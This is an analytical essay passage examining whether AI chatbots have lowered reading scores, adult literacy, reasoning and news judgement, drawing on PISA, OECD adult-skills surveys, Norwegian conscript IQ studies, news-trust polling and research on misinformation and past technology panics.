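Reading fell 14 points between 2022 and 2025, but three periods of data, one of them containing a pandemic, are too few to tell whether this was more than a continuation of the earlier decline. If reading had kept falling at its 2018–2022 rate, it would have lost about 8 points, leaving 6 for AI or something else to explain. But the decline was already speeding up. If it had kept speeding up by the same amount, reading would have lost 13 or 14 points, leaving little or nothing to explain.

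Scores in other subjects show little sign of a break in 2022. Mathematics scores fell by about 13 points between 2015 and 2022, mostly after 2018, and by another 9 points by 2025, roughly the same yearly rate. Science scores didn't fall at all after 2022. If chatbots were lowering scores mainly by doing students' homework, mathematics should have been among the worst affected, since records from the ALEKS platform suggest that students use AI heavily for it.

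Some groups also escaped the decline while chatbots were spreading. *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (Sawchuk, 2026) notes that UK students read as well in 2025 as in 2022. In the United States, a separate long-running test found that 9-year-olds improved in reading and mathematics between 2022 and 2025, while 13-year-olds did about as well as in 2023 (Dallas Express, *Only 14% Of 13-Year-Olds Read For Fun Daily As NAEP Scores Released*). The younger children's gains may partly be a recovery from the pandemic, but these results make it hard to argue that access to chatbots is enough to lower children's scores.

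Chatbots can't have started the decline, because it began before they were widely used, but other kinds of AI could have. When reading scores peaked in 2012, social media companies were already using algorithms to choose what people saw. Smartphones were spreading at the same time, so we can't tell from the dates which of them mattered, if either did.

### Adult literacy and who is counted

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests how well people aged 16 to 65 understand and evaluate what they read. *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares results from 27 countries and regions in a first round, from 2011 to 2017, and a second, in 2022 and 2023. Literacy scores rose in 2 of them, stayed about the same in 14 and fell in 11. The changes ranged from a gain of 15 points in Finland to a loss of 31 in Poland, where many people's unusual answers make the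 result less reliable. Chatbots like ChatGPT had been available for less than a year during the second round, so they can explain hardly any of these changes.

An earlier survey extends the comparison back to the 1990s for 17 countries. Over that period, average literacy changed by less than 20 points in all of them except Poland and Sweden. In the United States and Czechia, it was stable until the 2010s and then fell.

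Part of the recent change comes from shifts in the makeup of the population. Austria's score fell by 11.9 points, but the OECD estimates that it would have fallen by only 5.6 if the mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds had stayed the same. With the same adjustment, Norway's and Sweden's scores would have improved.

Rising education levels can hide falling skills in a national average. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* reports that average literacy fell by 19 points among the least educated adults, 12 among those with a mid-level education and 9 among graduates, but the overall average fell only slightly. Suppose graduates score 290 and everyone else 240, and the share of graduates rises from 30% to 45%. If both groups lose 10 points, the national average falls by only 2.5 points.

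Even those losses within groups don't prove that anyone reads worse. When universities expand, some people who would once have left school early become graduates. If they read better than the average non-graduate but worse than the average graduate, both groups' averages can fall although nobody's reading has changed.

### What Norwegian brothers show

For most of the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found the trend had reversed in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

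The Norwegian army tests nearly all young men. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied those born between 1962 and 1991. The World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018) reports that men born in 1991 scored five points lower than men born in 1975. That is about three points a decade, as fast as scores had once risen.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg wanted to know whether the population had changed or whether the same kinds of people were doing worse. The average could have fallen because of immigration, or because parents with lower scores were having more children. In either case, two brothers born ten years apart should do about equally well, since they have the same parents. If growing up in Norway had changed instead, the younger brother should do worse. (Younger brothers tend to score slightly lower in any year, so the researchers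 have to allow for birth order.)

The younger brothers did score lower, by as much as the national trend predicted. TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, an account of the study for general readers, adds that the raw data understated the decline. Men with missing scores tended to have low-scoring brothers, so their scores would probably have lowered the average.

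Comparing brothers rules out a change in the kinds of families being tested, but not a change in what the test measures. If a vocabulary question uses a word that is going out of fashion, the younger brother is less likely to know it, even if he reasons just as well. Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, describe a 2025 study by Nordmo and colleagues that attributes the Norwegian trend partly to such changes. Wahlkrantz and Melin point out that a real decline may have happened as well.

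The youngest men in the Norwegian study took the IQ test more than ten years before ChatGPT appeared. The test measures reasoning with shapes, numbers and words, whereas judging a news report depends on background knowledge and knowing whom to trust. The study is most useful as a model for future research. If younger siblings began to do worse than older ones on a test of news judgement, researchers could rule out many explanations based on changes in the makeup of the population.

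### Political knowledge and news judgement

Americans' political knowledge has changed little. Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter (1996), in *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters*, found that people in 1989 knew about as much as people in the 1940s and 1950s. Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion in 2007. That year, 69% of adults could name the vice president, down from 74% in 1989, but more knew which party controlled the House of Representatives.

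This record is less impressive than it looks, because Americans had far more schooling by 1989 than in the 1940s. Still, it is evidence against the idea that television or the early internet greatly reduced what people knew.

One measure of civic knowledge has risen since chatbots arrived. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's yearly survey, the share of Americans who could name all three branches of government was 26% in 2016, 47% in 2022 and 70% in 2025. But people can learn the branches from a year of highly publicized constitutional disputes and still be poor at judging what they read about government.

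There is little long-running evidence on how well people judge news. Pfänder and Altay's large collection of headline tests doesn't show a trend over time. The International Computer and Information Literacy Study, which tests 13- and 14-year-olds partly on how well they evaluate online information, comes closer to showing one. American students' average score fell from 519 in 2018 to 482 in the spring of 2023, too soon for chatbots to be a likely cause. Australia Reads' *New PISA data reveals Australian students' reading scores at an all-time low* says that PISA 2025 found over half of students may be vulnerable to misinformation, but a single result can't show whether that share has grown.

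### Falling trust in the news

Trust in the news has fallen much further than any test score. Since the 1970s, Gallup has asked Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share with at least a fair amount of trust was 72% in 1976, 32% in 2016 and 28% in 2025.

This isn't a measure of judgement, because people should trust the news less if its quality has fallen, and Gallup's question doesn't measure quality.

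In 2025, 51% of Democrats trusted the media and only 8% of Republicans did, which suggests that trust depends on more than the quality of reporting. Some of that gap may come from people thinking of different outlets when they answer. To find out whether trust follows quality, researchers would have to track the accuracy of particular outlets and check whether the ones that got worse lost the most trust. Whatever caused the fall in trust, most of it happened before anyone could ask a chatbot about the news.

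### The sceptics' case

Many researchers think the alarm about misinformation is greater than the evidence supports. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024) that most people see very little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe already motivated to look for it. They therefore think algorithms deserve less blame than they usually get.

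In a study of Twitter during the 2016 US election, Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up about 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption, and that people spent far more time on entertainment than on news of any kind.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) extended the argument to AI in *Misinformation Reloaded?* They expected AI to make false content easier to produce, but thought this would matter little because misinformation is limited by demand rather than supply. People who want to believe that an election was stolen can already find more articles supporting that belief than they could ever read. They also doubted that tailoring messages to individuals would make them much more persuasive, or that more realistic fakes would change much,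 since crude ones already satisfy the people who want them.

This last prediction has held up fairly well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information about listeners adds little to AI's persuasive effect. But they also found that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people, which the sceptics' argument gave little reason to expect.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that warnings about AI had been exaggerated. They argued that voters have many reasons for their choices and that mass persuasion is hard.

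*Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, 2025) replies that misinformation looks rare only under narrow definitions, and that experiments show it can change beliefs and behaviour. A 2024 study by Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand supports the point about definitions. They estimated that vaccine-sceptical Facebook posts that fact-checkers had not flagged did 46 times as much to discourage vaccination as those flagged as false. One widely seen news story reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. The death was real, but readers could see how little it proved only if they asked how many doctors die in any two weeks.

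Counting falsehoods misses the errors people make when they judge accurate information. But people were drawing bad conclusions from true stories long before chatbots, so this objection supports concern about judgement more than concern about AI.

### Radio, television and search engines

Sceptics can also point to many earlier alarms that proved false. In 1938, American newspapers reported that Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds* had caused mass panic about an invasion from Mars. In *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013), Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow found little evidence of such a panic. In a ratings survey of 5,000 households that night, only about 2% said they were listening to the play. Newspapers had a motive to make radio look irresponsible, because it was taking their advertisers.

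Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) describes a recurring pattern. A new technology becomes popular, people worry about its effects on the young, and researchers start studying it almost from scratch. By the time they have good evidence, the public is worrying about a newer technology.

Television is a harder case for the sceptics, because some of the worry about it was justified. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) compares American cities that got television in different years. When television arrived, people read fewer newspapers, knew less about politics and voted less. Gentzkow estimates that it accounts for between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. Television could have this effect without misleading anyone, by drawing people away from newspapers with more entertaining programmes.

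In *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (2019), Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed used a similar method in Norway and found that boys who grew up with more access to commercial cable television had lower cognitive ability as young men. If they are right, television could be one of the changes that made younger brothers do worse than older ones. But Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2008 that early access to television had, if anything, slightly raised American children's test scores, so the effect may depend on what television replaces.

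The evidence on search engines is still unsettled. In 2008 the writer Nicholas Carr asked in The Atlantic whether Google was making people stupid. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remember facts less well when they expect to be able to look them up. They also reported that difficult questions make people think of computers, but another team that repeated that experiment in 2018 didn't find the effect.

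The history is therefore a reason to be cautious about confident predictions of decline, but a weaker reason to expect no harm. People are also more likely to remember alarms that now seem silly. They don't usually describe television's effect on voter turnout as a moral panic, because the damage was gradual and few people noticed it.

### Truth Decay

The best-known attempt to compare the present with earlier periods is *Truth Decay* (2018), by Jennifer Kavanagh and Michael Rich of RAND, an American research institute. They describe four trends in American public life: growing disagreement about facts, a blurring line between fact and opinion, more opinion relative to fact, and falling trust in once-respected sources.

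Kavanagh and Rich then looked for the same trends in the 1880s and 1890s, the 1920s and 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s. They found that opinion had crowded out fact before, for example in the sensational newspapers of the 1890s, and that trust had also fallen. But they found no clear evidence that disagreement about facts had grown in those periods, so they suggest that this trend is new.

That conclusion relies partly on missing data. Pollsters didn't ask Americans in the 1890s what they believed, so disagreement about facts could have grown without leaving much of a record. Kavanagh and Rich also report that more rigorous journalism and new efforts to hold officials to account helped end earlier periods, which suggests that a society can regain some of what it has lost. The trends they describe were already well under way in 2018, so their book, like that year's PISA results, isn't evidence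 against chatbots.

### Does low exposure to falsehood settle the matter?

The sceptics' strongest evidence concerns what people see, while the worry about AI is increasingly about who evaluates it. In a study like Grinberg's, a woman who never visits dubious websites but asks a chatbot to judge every political claim she hears would have no recorded exposure to fake news. That result would be the same whether she was losing the ability to judge claims for herself or getting better answers than she would have reached alone.

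Reliance on AI is also much more widespread than exposure to fake news. Pew found that most American adults read AI summaries in search results, whereas 1% of Twitter users accounted for most exposure to fake news on the site. The argument that the problem is confined to a fringe therefore doesn't apply to AI. The sceptics' point about demand applies better. People usually ask a chatbot a question to learn the answer, which gives developers some reason to make the answers accurate.

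The two sides predict different patterns in the long-running data. If AI is speeding up the decline in reading, scores should fall fastest in the countries and schools where students use it to avoid reading, after adjusting for differences that existed before 2022. If the sceptics are right, scores should follow the older causes, such as absence and the loss of reading for pleasure, whether or not students use chatbots. PISA already asks students about both. The next round, due in 2029, will test children who were about nine when ChatGPT came out.
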